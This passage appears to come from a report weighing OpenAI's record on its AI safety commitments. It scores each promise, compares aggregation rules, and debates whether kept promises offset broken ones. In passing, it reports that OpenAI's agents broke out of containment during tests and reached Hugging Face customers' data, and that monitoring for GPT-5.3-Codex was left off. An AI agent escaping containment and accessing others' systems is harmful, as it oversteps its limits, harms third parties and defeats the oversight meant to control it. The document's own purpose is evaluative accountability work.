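| Safety Evaluations Hub | 5 | 1 | – |
| Government testing | 7 | 2 | – |
| Independent testing | 7 | 2 | – |
| ChatGPT Agent safeguards | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Astra safeguards and pause | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Superalignment's computing power | 1 | 3 | 1 |
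| Containing agents during tests | 1 | 5 | – |

The example leaves out GPT-4o's one-week tests and the late notifications because OpenAI had promised too little about them for a score to mean much.

**Counting promises** is the simplest rule. If a score of 6 or more counts as kept, OpenAI kept five of eight promises. The total is eight rather than nine because OpenAI never clearly promised to contain its agents. This rule gives a web page of test scores the same weight as a safeguard against biological weapons, and it ignores the break-in. If the cut-off were 7, Astra would no longer count as kept, and the number of kept promises would fall to four.

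**Weighting by severity** corrects for the first two problems. We multiply each score by its severity weight, add up the results and divide by the total weight, which gives 135 ÷ 28, or 4.8 out of 10. This is only slightly below the plain average of the nine scores, 5.2, because the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and Astra also concern severe risks, and OpenAI did fairly well on those. Without the containment failure, the weighted score would be 5.7.

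**Judging by the weakest safeguard** gives OpenAI 1 out of 10, its score for containment. The argument for this rule is that a dangerous model needs only one way out. OpenAI's filters for ChatGPT users, for example, did nothing to protect Hugging Face. But the rule gives a company no credit for anything else it does well, and one bad month can determine the score for three years. It works better for judging OpenAI's safety at a particular time. OpenAI had strengthened its containment by September 2026, so the July score was out of date.

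One way to predict whether OpenAI will keep its next costly promise is to average its scores on similar promises, giving more weight to recent ones. The four relevant scores, from oldest to newest, are 1, 8, 4 and 6. Weighting them 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives an average of 5.3, which suggests OpenAI would partly keep the promise. Four cases are far too few for a reliable forecast, and the average doesn't show a more useful prediction, that OpenAI will probably protect its public products before it fully protects its internal work.

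The prediction also depends on the promise still existing when OpenAI has to keep it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) described the institute's index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative. The index's reviewers had criticised OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause. In OpenAI's case, they pointed to the clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor does. A month later OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra without using that clause. This counts in its favour, but OpenAI could still use the clause for its next model.

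The right rule for weighing the record depends on the decision being made. Someone deciding whether to trust a system card should look at OpenAI's record on system cards. A regulator deciding whether to allow a dangerous experiment has good reason to look for the weakest safeguard. For anyone deciding how far to rely on voluntary promises in general, OpenAI's record on promises that required it to give something up is the most relevant, even though that record is short.

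### Should kept promises offset broken ones?

There are good reasons to give OpenAI some credit. A kept promise is evidence that a procedure works. OpenAI had protections against misuse ready when it launched ChatGPT Agent and later models, which would have been difficult for a company that made promises only for publicity.

Credit also affects what companies do next. If critics treat a company that keeps most of its promises like one that makes none, the safest course is to promise nothing, or to use wording so vague that nobody can show a breach. Punishing companies too harshly for honest admissions, such as OpenAI's about its monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex, similarly encourages them to say less.

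But a kept promise can't always make up for a broken one. Disclosure, for example, can't compensate for a failure of containment, because the two address different risks and mostly benefit different people. Publishing a system card on time did not make Hugging Face's customers any safer, and OpenAI's detailed report after the attack did not undo the access to their data.

OpenAI also chose what to promise, and it left out a minimum time for outside testing and any clear commitment to contain its agents. A high share of kept promises may therefore reflect careful drafting as much as good conduct. A company can also raise its share by adding easy promises. If OpenAI made ten more commitments to publish routine documents and kept them all, its share would rise from 5 of 8 to 15 of 18, with no change in the risk from its models.

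The argument about incentives is a reason to give credit, but not to let that credit cancel a failure elsewhere. Critics can praise OpenAI for its system cards and still hold it fully responsible for the break-in. They can also give more credit for promises that are specific, demanding and easy for outsiders to check, which would make vague promises less attractive.

It makes the most sense to let a kept commitment offset a shortfall when both concern the same kind of risk. The monitoring OpenAI introduced for Astra addresses the fault that let its agents reach Hugging Face, so it can reasonably improve our view of the company's containment. Similarly, system cards published on time can make up for the late GPT-4o card, but not for the monitors OpenAI had left off.
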